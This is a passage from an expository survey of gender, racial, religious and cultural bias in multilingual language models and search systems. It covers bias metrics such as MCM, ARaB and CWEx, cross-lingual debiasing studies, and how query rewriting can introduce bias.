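MCM = (1/|S|) × Σ std[ p(S_j, t₁), p(S_j, t₂), …, p(S_j, t_m) ]

Here S is the set of templates, t₁ to t_m are the groups, and p is the probability the model gives to "positive". The MCM is the standard deviation of p across groups for each template, averaged over the templates. It would be zero if all groups scored the same, and 0.1 if half the groups always scored 0.4 and the other half 0.6. The MCM does not show which groups do better, so the researchers also compared each group's score with the average for all groups.

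In mBERT and in XLM-R, another multilingual model, sentences about Black people scored below average in all five languages. Sentences about African Americans did not follow this pattern, although the groups overlap. Models also tended to favour speakers of the test language. In mBERT, sentences about Italian women scored 0.118 above average in Italian and 0.013 below it in English. Some preferences changed direction between languages. Sentences about Indian women scored 0.077 above average in English, which is an official language of India, and 0.039 below it in Spanish.

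The religion mentioned most in a language's Wikipedia, such as Buddhism in Chinese, generally scored higher than the others. In XLM-R the gap was between 0.05 and 0.12. Levy and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women in the gender-only sentences, though 54 sentences are too few to rule one out.

To isolate the effect of pretraining, they trained new models on Wikipedia: one per language, one on all five languages together, and one on a five-language sample no larger than the text for a single language. They then fine-tuned (further trained) each model on sentiment data in one language.

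Levy and colleagues report accuracy for both multilingual versions, but they give only one set of bias scores and don't say which version it describes. Their data therefore cannot show whether equal or full data affects bias more. The table gives the MCM for sentences about women, first with pretraining in one language and then with multilingual pretraining.

| Language | Race | Religion | Nationality |
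|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.079 → 0.063 | 0.112 → 0.099 | 0.014 → 0.019 |
| Spanish | 0.090 → 0.065 | 0.071 → 0.071 | 0.027 → 0.025 |
| Chinese | 0.050 → 0.034 | 0.063 → 0.122 | 0.035 → 0.024 |
| Italian | 0.121 → 0.131 | 0.100 → 0.104 | 0.023 → 0.049 |
| Hebrew | 0.071 → 0.081 | 0.172 → 0.136 | 0.064 → 0.084 |

Bias fell in seven cases, rose in seven and stayed the same in one. In Chinese, the score for religion almost doubled, while the scores for race and nationality fell by about a third. Levy and colleagues conclude that multilingual pretraining has no consistent effect on bias. That seems right, and some of the smaller changes may be noise.

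The accuracy figures are also a reason for caution, because a model that cannot do the task and scores every sentence near 0.5 has a low MCM. A falling MCM is therefore not always an improvement. On the race sentences, Spanish accuracy fell from 94.6% with Spanish pretraining to 83.5% with multilingual pretraining on equal data and 86.3% on full data. English accuracy also fell on equal data but rose on full data, from 94.4% to 98.5%.

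Fine-tuning had a larger effect. When the researchers fine-tuned mBERT on sentiment data in all five languages instead of one, the MCM for sentences about women rose in 13 of 15 cases. For nationality in Hebrew, it rose from 0.078 to 0.202. But the sentiment data came from Amazon reviews in English, Spanish and Chinese, comments on politicians' Facebook pages in Hebrew, and tweets and hotel reviews in Italian. When the researchers used only the Amazon reviews, in three languages, the models' scores shifted less. Part of the apparent effect of mixing languages may therefore come from mixing different kinds of text.

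A later experiment with larger models was more favourable to multilingual pretraining. In *Do Multilingual Large Language Models Mitigate Stereotype Bias?*, Nie, Fromm and colleagues (2024) trained five models on one language each (English, German, French, Italian or Spanish), using 52 billion tokens per model. They trained a sixth on a comparable amount of text, split equally among the five languages. The multilingual model was less biased and more accurate than the others on two translated tests. One of the tests, BBQ, checks whether a model answers from a stereotype when the text does not settle the question. Its bias score for such questions is multiplied by the error rate, so a more accurate model scores lower even if its mistakes are just as stereotyped. The two studies also used different tasks, languages and model sizes, any of which might explain the different results.

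### Local and Western names in nine Asian languages

Race and nationality templates can miss cultural bias, such as a model's tendency to suggest lasagne where a Pakistani writer would expect nihari. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) tests for this bias in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese, Urdu, Hindi, Malayalam, Marathi and Gujarati. It contains 19,530 names of authors, dishes, drinks, people, places and sports clubs from Wikidata and the web, and native speakers labelled each as local or Western. It also includes 2,173 short social media texts, each with a name removed. In one, a Korean speaker writes about a drink they must have when they go to Korea.

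The Cultural Bias Score (CBS) compares every local name with every Western one:

CBS = (1/NM) × Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[ P(bⱼ | c) > P(aᵢ | c) ]

There are N local names a and M Western names b. The bracket is 1 if the model assigns the Western name a higher probability in the context c, and 0 otherwise. Two local and two Western drinks make four pairs, so if the Western drink is more probable in only one pair, the score is 25%.

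Naous and colleagues tested Llama 3.3, Qwen 2.5, Aya Expanse and Gemma 3, all of which newer models have since overtaken. A score of 50% would mean no preference for local names, and the score should be close to zero when only a local name would fit. In those cases it was mostly between 30% and 40%, only slightly lower than when any name would fit. The models therefore leaned towards local names, but a clear cultural cue barely strengthened this preference. Qwen, which the Chinese company Alibaba developed, did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

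The CBS may partly reflect how a model splits text in a given script into tokens, as well as its biases. When a model splits a name into several tokens, the researchers multiply the tokens' probabilities, so names with more tokens tend to get lower probabilities.

A second test put local and Western names into the same posts and asked the models to judge the sentiment. Llama and Gemma tended to link Western names with negative sentiment, while Qwen often linked Asian names with positive sentiment, especially in Indian languages. A general preference for the West would not produce this pattern.

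The third test is the closest to question answering. The model reads a paragraph and has to pick out a name in the paragraph. The table shows accuracy for local names minus accuracy for Western names, in percentage points, so a negative number means the model did better with Western names.

| Language | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Aya Expanse 32B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | −1.3 | 0.4 | 2.8 | −1.4 |
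| Japanese | 7.6 | 18.9 | 8.8 | 16.4 |
| Korean | 9.7 | 16.5 | 13.9 | 7.9 |
| Vietnamese | −13.5 | −14.3 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Urdu | −4.7 | −5.0 | 0.1 | 21.1 |
| Hindi | 10.1 | 3.6 | 11.5 | 6.8 |

Nine of these 24 gaps are larger than 10 points, compared with three when the researchers ran the same test in English translation. A generator may fail to use a good passage because of whose names are in it, and the problem is worse outside English. The exact figures are uncertain because each language had only 47 to 78 paragraphs.

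### How much of a bias the languages share

*Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compares English and Swahili and argues that bias "transforms" between languages rather than simply transferring. The same model produced stereotypes at different rates in the two languages, with the largest differences on culturally specific topics. The researchers think that a model learns its associations with "a refugee" separately in each language, from the words that tend to appear alongside the term in that language's text. Their results fit this explanation, but the outputs alone cannot confirm it.

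Tumurchuluun, Al Ghussin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Stereotypes from Representation to Output in Multilingual LLMs*, examined the internals of three models with eight or nine billion parameters, using a version of BBQ in English, Spanish, Dutch and Turkish. In one item, a grandson and his grandfather are trying to book a cab by phone, and the model is asked which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. With no further evidence, Llama 3.1 8B chose the grandfather in English, Spanish and Dutch, and correctly declined to choose in Turkish. When the text added that the grandson was struggling with the app, the model still chose the grandfather in Dutch.

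The researchers used sparse autoencoders, tools that break down a model's internal numbers into simpler features. They selected features that responded differently to stereotyped and other answers, then switched them off one at a time and measured the change in bias on a separate test in English, Spanish and Dutch. Only 6% to 18% of the features had similar effects across languages. None had similar effects across all the social categories, and switching a feature off sometimes increased bias. These percentages depend on the cutoff for "similar" and on the autoencoders, but they suggest that most of the internal processing behind a stereotype is not shared even among three European languages.

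Studies differ on how much removing a bias in English also removes it in other languages, as it would if the bias were fully shared. *Bias Beyond English* reports that debiasing on English Wikipedia carried over to four other languages. Vashishtha, Ahuja and Sitaram (2023), in *On Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Biases in Multilingual Settings*, found much less transfer to six Indian languages. They took sentences such as "The doctor went to his home", added copies with the gender swapped, and trained the models further on both. Their score runs from 0 for no gender bias to 1 for the maximum.

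Debiasing XLM-R with English sentences only lowered its bias score from 0.78 to 0.61 in English, but only from 0.89 to 0.85 on average in the Indian languages. Debiasing with all six Indian languages together lowered their average to 0.77. Debiasing seems to transfer best between languages with a similar culture, so a developer who has checked only English cannot assume that Hindi users benefit.

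### Whether scores inside a model predict what it does

Tumurchuluun and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal numbers. The probes were best at telling stereotyped answers from correct ones in the middle layers of the models. The final layers had the most influence on the output, 36% to 53% of the model's depth later. A model can therefore contain information about a stereotype at a point where it has little direct effect on the answer. (Since the stereotyped answers were also wrong, the probes may have been detecting errors as well.)

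Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues had studied a simpler version of the problem using the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), the most common intrinsic measure at the time. For each word w, it computes

s(w, A, B) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b)

where cos measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, a ranges over a list A of, say, male words, and b over a list B of female words. If "salary" has an average similarity of 0.5 to the male words and 0.3 to the female ones, s is 0.2. WEAT adds up s for one set of words, such as those about careers, subtracts the total for another, such as those about family, and divides by a standard deviation.

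The researchers deliberately made embeddings more or less biased, built new systems with them, and checked whether the systems' bias changed accordingly. The systems were for coreference (working out whom a pronoun refers to) and hate speech detection. In English coreference, embedding bias and system bias had a moderate positive correlation for one type of embedding and none for another. In English hate speech detection, they were correlated on only one measure of performance, positively for one way of changing the bias and negatively for another. The Spanish results showed no overall trend.

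Part of the problem was that the two scores measured different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeats the analysis but computes WEAT with words taken from the tasks. The correlations for coreference became moderate to high, while those for hate speech stayed close to zero. Even with a WEAT score of 0, the coreference system's performance differed by about 0.1 F1 between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences.

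*Choose Your Lenses* (2022) shows that an intrinsic score that had correlated strongly with bias in use barely correlated with it (r² = 0.025) when the score was computed on a different dataset.

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned RoBERTa, an English pretrained model, to guess people's occupations from online biographies with the pronouns removed, and to detect toxic comments. Bias before and after fine-tuning correlated at 0.43 for occupations and 0.59 for toxicity. To try to explain the correlation, they debiased the pretrained model, added noise to it or skipped pretraining altogether, but the bias after fine-tuning mostly stayed the same. After debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had originally used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

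The fine-tuning data explained most of the correlation. Where the share of biographies using "she" in an occupation was 10% higher, the ratio of women's to men's recognition rates was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that ratio. But the data did not fully explain the bias, because balancing the number of men and women in each occupation hardly reduced it. In the toxicity task, removing every mention of a group from the training comments eliminated the pattern of bias only if the model had not been pretrained.

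Sivakumar and colleagues later found strong correlations, but for prompting rather than fine-tuning, so their findings do not contradict this result. The correlations stayed at 0.90 or above when the researchers varied the worked examples in the prompt, and prompts designed to reduce bias did not do so consistently. Sivakumar and colleagues make no claim about cause. The debate has continued, including in a 2026 paper titled *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*.

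An intrinsic score is thus most informative when it measures the same bias as the task and the model has not been retrained, but retrievers usually have been retrained. Steed and colleagues studied only classification in English. If their result extends to search, the questions and passages used to train a retriever deserve at least as much scrutiny as the pretrained model.

### Why translated tests can fail

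Most bias tests were first written in English, and even an accurate translation can measure the wrong thing, partly because of grammar. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues found that in the existing Spanish version of WEAT, almost all the science and art words were grammatically feminine, including "ciencia" (science), "geometría" (geometry) and "novela" (novel). Words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar embeddings, so the test mixed the effects of grammar with those of stereotypes. The researchers replaced many of the nouns with adjectives that have masculine and feminine forms, such as "científico" and "científica" (scientific).

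Some tests cannot be fixed this way. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", an English reader has to work out who "she" is. Spanish marks the gender of the nurse and the farmer, which can reveal the answer, so Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues did not run the coreference test in Spanish. In Hindi, the verb changes with the gender of the subject, so Vashishtha and colleagues needed two versions of even a simple template like "{PERSON} likes to {BLANK}".

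Names also complicate bias tests. "Amy" is an ordinary name in English, but in Spanish it is rare and sounds upper-class, so a test that uses it also measures attitudes to class. Most Indian surnames indicate caste, religion and region. Vashishtha and colleagues chose names from the communities that speak each language, because English names would have revealed little about how a model treats Indian women.

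The hardest problem in translating a bias test is that some stereotypes do not exist in the other culture. *How Different Is Stereotypical Bias Across Languages?* (2023) used an English test translated into German, French, Spanish and Turkish. English models scored as the most biased and Turkish models as the least. This could mean either that Turkish models are fairer or that Turkish text contains other stereotypes that the test does not cover.

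When Nie and colleagues had their machine translations checked, the Spanish reviewer rated 54 of 58 sentences as correct but saw no bias in 16 of them. The two French reviewers together found only one sentence without bias. Of the two German reviewers, who read the same translations, one saw no bias in nine sentences and the other in four. People disagree about what counts as a stereotype even within one language, so a single reviewer per language is a weak safeguard.

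Comparisons of bias across languages can also be distorted if a model refuses to answer more often in some languages than in others. Yu, Choi and Kim (2025), in *Delving into Multilingual Ethical Bias*, requested unacceptable answers to the same sensitive questions in six languages, and the model refused more often in Hindi, Chinese and Korean than in Spanish or German. A low count of stereotyped answers in Hindi might therefore reflect more refusals rather than weaker stereotypes.

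Writing a test in each language from the start avoids many of these problems, but it takes a lot of work and makes languages harder to compare. Camellia took a year of work with native speakers. Its texts are the same only across the four Indian languages, so a higher score in Korean than in Japanese may partly reflect which posts the researchers chose.

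## Gender in the passages that search models rank highest

A search model can return more text about men than about women even when the question has nothing to do with gender. Steed and colleagues studied classifiers, so their results don't show how much of a pretrained model's bias carries over to a search model. Researchers have tested search models directly by giving them queries without gendered words and counting the gendered words in the top-ranked passages. Almost all of these tests are in English.

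### The 2020 comparison

Rekabsaz and Schedl (2020), in *Do Neural Ranking Models Intensify Gender Bias?*, compared seven search models on MS MARCO, a collection of 8.8 million web passages with questions that people typed into Bing. The simplest, BM25, is a formula that scores a passage by the words it shares with the query, giving more weight to rare words. The other six are neural networks that reorder BM25's results. Four of these build on embeddings of single words, and two are versions of BERT, the English counterpart of mBERT, fine-tuned on MS MARCO.

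The researchers wanted queries like "what is the meaning of resurrect", which give no reason to prefer passages about either gender. They measured how far each model's results leaned male or female for every test query, and pooled the queries with the strongest lean in each direction. Crowd workers then classified the 3,924 pooled queries and found 1,765 without gendered content. Selecting extreme cases makes differences between models easier to see, but the scores may overstate how far results lean in ordinary searches.

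Each passage gets a male score and a female score, based on 32 words per gender, such as "he" and "man" or "she" and "woman". In the Boolean version, the score is 1 if any of the words appears and 0 otherwise. In the term-frequency version, it is the sum of the logarithms of the number of times each word appears. Let gᵢ be the male score minus the female score for the passage at rank i. For the top t passages, Rank Bias (RaB) is the average:

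RaB_t = (1/t) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_t)

Average Rank Bias (ARaB) computes Rank Bias after each position in the list and averages the results:

ARaB_t = (1/t) × (RaB₁ + RaB₂ + … + RaB_t)

A model's overall score is its average across all the queries. Positive scores lean male and negative ones female.

Suppose three passages score +2, 0 and −1, in that order. Rank Bias is the average score, 0.33. ARaB is the average of the running averages after one, two and three passages (2, 1 and 0.33), which is 1.11. Reversing the order leaves Rank Bias at 0.33 but changes the running averages to −1, −0.5 and 0.33, so ARaB falls to −0.39. In a list of three, the first passage has 61% of the weight in ARaB and the last has 11%.

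All seven models leaned male. The table gives their scores for the top ten passages.

| Model | ARaB, term frequency | ARaB, Boolean | Rank Bias, Boolean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.076 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| KNRM | 0.090 | 0.037 | 0.041 |
| MatchPyramid | 0.089 | 0.047 | 0.047 |
| PACRR | 0.104 | 0.042 | 0.043 |
| ConvKNRM | 0.066 | 0.037 | 0.045 |
| BERT-Base | 0.102 | 0.057 | 0.056 |
| BERT-Large | 0.100 | 0.054 | 0.052 |

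The neural models scored higher than BM25 for gender bias in all but a few of 96 comparisons. The BERT models had the most bias overall and were also the best at finding relevant passages.

The last column is the easiest to interpret. It is the share of passages containing a male word minus the share containing a female one, which is 5.6 percentage points for BERT-Base and 3.9 for BM25. Replacing BM25 with BERT-Base therefore widens the gap by one passage for every six lists of ten passages. Few users would notice this in a single search, though the effect could accumulate over millions of searches.

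### How much comes from pretraining

Rekabsaz and Schedl trained two versions of each of the four models that use word embeddings. One version started with GloVe embeddings, which are pretrained on a large body of text, and the other started with random ones. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the GloVe version leaned male at least as much as the other. PACRR's term-frequency ARaB for the top ten passages was 0.104 with GloVe and 0.085 without.

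This is fairly direct evidence that search models inherit bias. But PACRR leaned further male than BM25 even when it started from random numbers, so training on search data or the model's design must also contribute. The experiment included no BERT model without pretraining, so it cannot show how much of BERT's male lean was inherited.

In *Debiasing Gender Bias in Information Retrieval Models*, Sundararaman and Subramanian (2022) came closer to isolating BERT's contribution by leaving its pretrained weights unchanged and training only a small final layer to judge relevance. Their data came from Grep-BiasIR, an English test set in which each document has a male, a female and a neutral version. They trained the layer on one of its seven topics at a time and tested on all seven.

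For six of the seven training topics, the male version outscored the female one more often than the reverse. After training on careers, for example, the male version scored highest of the three in 31% of cases and the female version in 13%. After training on child care, the female version scored highest in 30% of cases and the male version in 16%. The training data contained equal numbers of male and female versions, so the associations probably came from BERT, while the training topic affected which gender they favored. The exact percentages are uncertain because the test set is small.

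Training for search can also weaken an inherited bias. In *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement*, Fabris, Purpura and colleagues (2020) measured whether queries with female associations tend to return documents with female associations, and likewise for male associations, using 249 queries and about 528,000 news articles. A simple search engine that compared averaged word embeddings scored 84% higher on this measure than a perfect engine that returned only the relevant documents. MatchPyramid, which used the same embeddings but was also trained to rank, scored only 6% higher than the perfect engine.

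Retrievers that use BERT and are trained on the same data can still differ considerably in gender bias. Li, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Debiasing Neural Retrieval via In-batch Balancing Regularization*, trained two small BERT retrievers on MS MARCO. For the top five passages, the smaller one had a Rank Bias of 0.091 and the larger one 0.016.

### What the word counts miss

The finding that BERT's results are more gender-biased than BM25's depends on the measure. In *Societal Biases in Retrieved Contents*, Rekabsaz, Kopeinik and Schedl (2021) gave each passage a neutrality score from 0 to 1. A passage with at most one gendered word scores 1, one with six female words and four male ones scores 0.8, and one with several gendered words, all for the same gender, scores 0. The researchers averaged these scores, giving more weight to higher ranks, and divided the result by the best score that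 any ordering of the top 200 candidates could achieve.

One study tested search models on 215 queries for which its researchers judged that gender bias would be socially harmful, such as "how important is a governor?". On its fairness measure, where a higher score means less gender bias, BM25 scored 0.786 and two small BERT models scored about 0.85. On a second set of 30 queries, BM25 scored slightly higher than the BERT models, but all the models were close to the maximum.

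The researchers attribute BM25's poor result on the first set to noisier search results. The two studies also used different queries, word lists and sizes of BERT. Another possible reason is that male and female passages cancel out in ARaB but not in the neutrality score. A model that returned only male passages for half the queries and only female ones for the other half could have an ARaB of zero. *Measuring Bias in a Ranked List using Term-based Representations* (2024) also criticises ARaB because it has no upper or lower limit, so its values for different queries are not properly comparable.

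Klasnja, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *On the Characteristics of Ranking-based Gender Bias Measures*, tested the measures on the 1,765 queries from 2020. They used each measure to sort the queries into four groups, from most to least biased. In the two middle groups, ARaB and the neutrality measure agreed on only about half the queries. Randomly removing words from the list also changed the scores noticeably. A study that reports only one measure may therefore reach a conclusion that another measure would not support.

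Klasnja and colleagues also compared the ARaB scores with the results of a standard tool for analysing the psychological content of text. The scores correlated most strongly with references to men and references to women, as one would expect from a word count. But a gendered word does not necessarily express a stereotype. The measure counts a passage about Marie Curie's Nobel Prizes as female and a passage claiming that nurses are naturally gentle as neutral. In the term-frequency formula, a word that appears once adds log 1, which is zero, so only repeated words affect the score.

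Zero is also a debatable target. Most past US presidents were men, so an accurate set of passages about the presidency will contain more male words. Rekabsaz and Schedl acknowledge that ARaB does not account for the balance of the collection. Fabris and colleagues instead compare a search engine with a perfect one, which itself scores above zero because relevant documents share the query's vocabulary. The 2021 study compares rankers with a random ordering of the same 200 candidates, which scored 0.948. Every ranker scored lower, so the candidates alone do not explain the imbalance at the top. Neither standard is clearly best, since relevant documents and whole collections can be biased too.

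### Replacing the word list with a language model

Mousavian, Abbasiantaeb and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Rankings*, had language models label each passage as male, female or neutral. Their measure, Class-wise Weighted Exposure (CWEx), is

CWEx = α × E_neutral − (1 − α) × |E_male − E_female|

E is a label's exposure, its share of the total weight when the passage at rank i has a weight of 1/log₂(1 + i). The setting α, between 0 and 1, determines how much neutral passages count. If the top three passages are male, neutral and female, their weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.5, and their exposures are 0.47, 0.30 and 0.23. With α at 0.5, CWEx is 0.03. Three neutral passages would score 0.5, the maximum for that setting. Swapping the male and female passages does not change the score, so CWEx, unlike ARaB, does not show which gender a list favours.

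A language model can use context that a word count ignores. In one example, a nine-year-old boy visits a clinic with "his mother", who describes the difficulty of managing "her" son's hair. The word count rates the passage as neutral because it contains both male and female words. The language model labels it male because the patient is a boy, though neither label shows whether the passage is biased.

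To check the labels, Mousavian and colleagues had three crowd workers judge each of 893 MS MARCO passages. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The best combination of model and prompt, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with one worked example, reached 0.57, and the word list 0.39. But only four of the 16 combinations beat the word list on these passages. On Grep-BiasIR, whose documents differ in gender by design, the best combination reached 0.86 and the word list 0.27.

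For this check, crowd workers judged whether a passage was explicitly about one gender, with instructions to treat words like "nurse", "soldier" and "jewelry" as neutral. High agreement therefore means that a language model can identify the gender a passage is about, but not that it can recognise a stereotype, so CWEx shares the main problem of word lists, though it fixes some of their other errors.

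Mousavian and colleagues also compared rankers on 20 of the original 1,765 queries, using the human labels. With α at 0.5, BM25 scored 0.09 and BERT-Large scored 0.17, where a higher score is fairer. This agrees with the 2021 result rather than the 2020 one, though 20 queries are too few to be conclusive.

In *Measuring Bias in Search Results Through Retrieval List Comparison*, Ratz, Schedl and colleagues (2024) compare the results for a neutral query with those for male and female versions of it. They treat it as bias if the neutral results are more like those for one version than the other, which avoids having to judge the passages themselves.

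### Which parts of a retriever respond to gender

*A Mechanistic Analysis of Gender Sensitivity in Dense Retrieval Models* (Chen, de Rijke and Eickhoff, 2026) compared how five English retrievers score versions of a document that differ only in gender. This separates a model's response to gender from differences in the available text. Like CORA's retriever, the five compare embeddings of queries and passages. One document from the Grep-BiasIR dataset, for example, recommends nursing as a career for women, for men or for "you", depending on the version. Male versions tended to score higher than female ones, but both often scored lower than neutral ones.

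To find the source of the differences, the researchers ran a retriever on two versions of a document and copied internal numbers from one run into the other, one component at a time. If copying a component's numbers moves the score towards the other version's score, that component carries some of the gender signal. The signal was already present in the embeddings of the gendered words, before the first layer. A few attention heads, which pass information between words, then carried it into the final score. Most of the important heads were in the last layers.

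The same heads also helped to match words in the passage with words in the query. This makes the bias hard to remove, because switching off a head could make the search worse. Word matching also complicates the measurement, because some of the largest score differences arose from a word that the neutral version shared with the query, such as "partner" in "when is a partner too tall?". Switching off the heads did not remove these differences.

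Chen and colleagues then tried to change the scores by adding numbers that represent the difference between male and female versions. Adding them to the word embeddings shrank the gap whether the push was towards men or women, possibly just by adding noise. Adding them at the attention heads moved the preference in the intended direction. They tested this on 100 documents and did not report how it affected the quality of search results.

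### Reducing the lean and what it costs

*Controlling Gender Bias in Retrieval via a Backpack Architecture* (Afzali, Velae and colleagues, 2025) used a model that makes such adjustments easier. A Backpack model represents each word by several lists of numbers, called senses, and combines them according to context. The researchers identified the two senses that differed most between paired words such as "he" and "she", then halved the weight of those senses when ranking, without retraining the model.

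| Measure, top ten passages | Normal weights | Two senses halved |
|---|---|---|
| ARaB, term frequency | 0.064 | 0.056 |
| Rank Bias, term frequency | 0.064 | 0.053 |
| Rank Bias, Boolean | 0.047 | 0.039 |
| MRR | 0.334 | 0.325 |
| NDCG | 0.402 | 0.395 |

MRR and NDCG measure search quality and reward a ranker for placing relevant passages near the top. Halving the senses reduced bias by 12% to 17% and search quality by 2% to 3%. That is a modest gain for a small cost, and most of the male lean remained. The bias comparison included BM25 and four older neural models but no BERT or GPT-2 ranker, so it does not show whether a Backpack model is less biased than an ordinary pretrained model of similar quality. (The paper's formula subtracts male scores from female ones, the reverse of the 2020 definition, but its positive scores for BM25 suggest that this is a misprint.)

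The 2021 study reduced bias by retraining BERT. A second network was trained to detect gendered texts from BERT's internal representations, while BERT was trained to prevent that detection. The strongest version raised the larger BERT model's neutrality score from 0.854 to 0.931 but cut its MRR from 0.216 to 0.160. A milder version reached a neutrality score of 0.900 with almost no loss in MRR.

Both studies measured success by counting gendered words. A ranker could improve its score by avoiding passages that mention people, without treating women any more fairly. Researchers have also used ARaB to evaluate rewritten queries, and the same objection applies there.

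### Other languages

No published study appears to have tested Rank Bias or ARaB outside English, and translating the word list would not be enough to do so. English marks gender mainly in pronouns and in words such as "king" and "queen". Finnish pronouns do not mark it, so, as Gamboa and colleagues point out, "Hän oli arka" can mean "he was timid" or "she was timid", and a test cannot compare the two. A Finnish word list would lose the pronouns, which are the most common entries, and the scores would probably move towards zero even if the passages were mostly about men.

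Languages with grammatical gender have many gendered words that don't indicate a person's gender. Counting every feminine noun in Spanish would include "mesa" (table) and "persona" (person), which is feminine even when the person is a man. Counting only pronouns would miss many people, because Spanish speakers often leave pronouns out and indicate gender with a noun such as "abogada" (female lawyer). A masculine plural such as "profesores" (teachers) can refer to men or to a mixed group. In Hindi, sometimes only the verb marks gender, so a list of nouns and pronouns would miss it.

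These differences matter most when one list of results contains several languages. If a system replaced English passages with Finnish ones about the same men, its ARaB could fall, so a multilingual ARaB would partly measure which languages the system retrieved.

The closest test outside English compares rankings instead of counting words. García-Sardiña, Fabregat and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Gender Bias in Job Title Matching for Grammatical Gender Languages*, searched lists of job titles in German, Spanish, French and Portuguese, using the masculine and then the feminine form of the same title. They compared the two rankings, S and T, with Rank-Biased Overlap (RBO):

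RBO = (1/k) × Σ |S_d ∩ T_d| / d

For each depth d from 1 to k, the formula takes the share of the top d results that the rankings have in common, and averages these shares. Identical rankings score 1. If one ranking is A, B, C and the other is B, A, C, the shares are 0, 1 and 1, so RBO is 0.67.

Five multilingual models scored between 0.89 and 0.95 when searching lists of masculine job titles. Two random orderings of a long list would score about 0.5, so the rankings were similar but not identical. One model's largest difference in Spanish was between "abogado" and "abogada", the masculine and feminine words for "lawyer". Eight of the top 20 results for "abogada" contained words such as "assistant", "associate" or "intern", compared with two for "abogado".

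A woman searching for legal jobs with such a system would see more junior positions. This may be partly due to spelling, because "abogado" exactly matches the start of titles such as "abogado penalista" (criminal lawyer) and "abogada" does not. The researchers corrected only the Spanish translations by hand, so the results for the other three languages are less certain. A low gender difference also does not guarantee good search results. The model with the highest RBO in three of the four languages was the worst of the five at finding matching jobs.

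## What query rewriting adds to or removes from a search

In the Spanish job search, changing one letter of a query brought up more junior positions. Query rewriting changes the wording automatically, usually with a pretrained language model. The model may add a gender or country the user never mentioned, or drop one the user included, and the retriever then searches with the altered query.

### Four ways to rewrite a question

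The query "how to become a nurse" specifies no gender, country or culture. Each hypothetical rewrite below shows where a model's associations can enter the query.

Paraphrasing changes a query's wording but is meant to keep its meaning. A question about how nurses train might become "What training does a registered nurse need?" This adds little, but "registered nurse" is an official title only in some countries, so the new wording favours pages from those countries.

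Query expansion keeps the question and adds related terms, such as "nursing school" and "NCLEX", the licensing exam for nurses in the United States and Canada. A reader in Kenya would then get more pages about qualifying in North America.

HyDE (Hypothetical Document Embeddings) has a model write a passage that answers the question, then searches with the embedding of that passage instead of the question. The passage doesn't have to be true, because it is only used to find real passages that resemble it. Goyal, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *Masking or Mitigating?*, explain that such a passage can match the vocabulary and style of real documents better than a short question does. But if the model writes "A nurse begins her career with a four-year degree and then takes the NCLEX", it adds a gender and a region to the search. A related method, Query2Doc, joins the generated passage to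 the original question, so the search still uses the user's words.

In a conversation, the rewriter also has to replace pronouns with what they refer to. For example, a user who has mentioned a surgeon and a nurse at a clinic in Nairobi might then ask, "How did she become one?" A model that links "she" to the nurse by default will search for nursing courses, even if the user meant the surgeon. It may also leave out Nairobi. If the conversation is in Finnish, which has no gendered pronouns, a rewriter that works in English may have to choose between "he" and "she".

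There is some evidence for such defaults, mostly from studies of answers. *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that language models tend to fall back on Western associations when a prompt names no culture, even if it is in a non-Western language. *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture* (2026) found that the language of an everyday request for advice changed the cultural context of the answer. A Hindi question might therefore produce an invented passage about either American or Indian nursing, and either could be wrong for a Hindi speaker in Dubai. Neither study tested search, but HyDE searches with the kind of text they examined.

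### Expansion favours the best-known meaning

Abe, Takeoka and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Query Expansion Fails for Unfamiliar and Ambiguous Queries*, tested English searches with paraphrases, added keywords and invented answers. One of their datasets has questions about names shared by several people, places or things. With the retriever Contriever, adding keywords reduced the share of relevant passages in the top 100 from 72.8% to 53.7% for names with four or more meanings, and from 88.7% to 78.0% for names with two or three.

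The researchers then ranked the meanings of each name by Wikipedia page views. Rewriting generally helped, or did not harm, searches for the most popular meaning, but it did worse for rarer ones. Only paraphrasing combined with BM25 improved results at every level of popularity.

The meanings were not sorted by gender or country, so the results do not measure social or cultural bias, but they do suggest how such bias could arise. If a famous American and a little-known Kenyan share a name, query expansion would tend to add words about the American.

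The effect also depends on whether the model knows the answer. On MS MARCO, passages invented by Llama 3 8B raised BM25's score for search quality by 4.0 points out of 100 for questions the model could answer, but lowered it by 1.1 points for the rest. Abe and colleagues think wrong names in the invented passages cause much of the harm, because retrievers give names a lot of weight. They tested Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5. Newer models probably have fewer gaps in their knowledge, but the remaining gaps are likely to concern people and places that little has been written about.

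### Taking the extra words from search results

An older form of query expansion takes its new words from search results rather than from a language model. The system runs the original query, assumes that the top results are relevant, and adds their most distinctive words to a second search. Any bias in those results can then affect the query. For example, this method added "women" to the query "symptoms of heart attack" in *On the Orthogonality of Bias and Utility in Ad hoc Retrieval* (Bigdeli, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2021).

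To prevent this, they reordered the top results before taking words from them:

new score = (1 − λ) × relevance − λ × gender bias

The setting λ determines how much a passage's bias counts against it. When λ is 0, the method is ordinary query expansion. When λ is 0.5, a passage with a relevance of 0.8 and a bias of 0.6 scores 0.1, while one with a relevance of 0.6 and no bias scores 0.3, so the second is more likely to supply the words added to the query. The table shows how much the final top ten results lean male on four English test collections, measured with the term-frequency version of ARaB.

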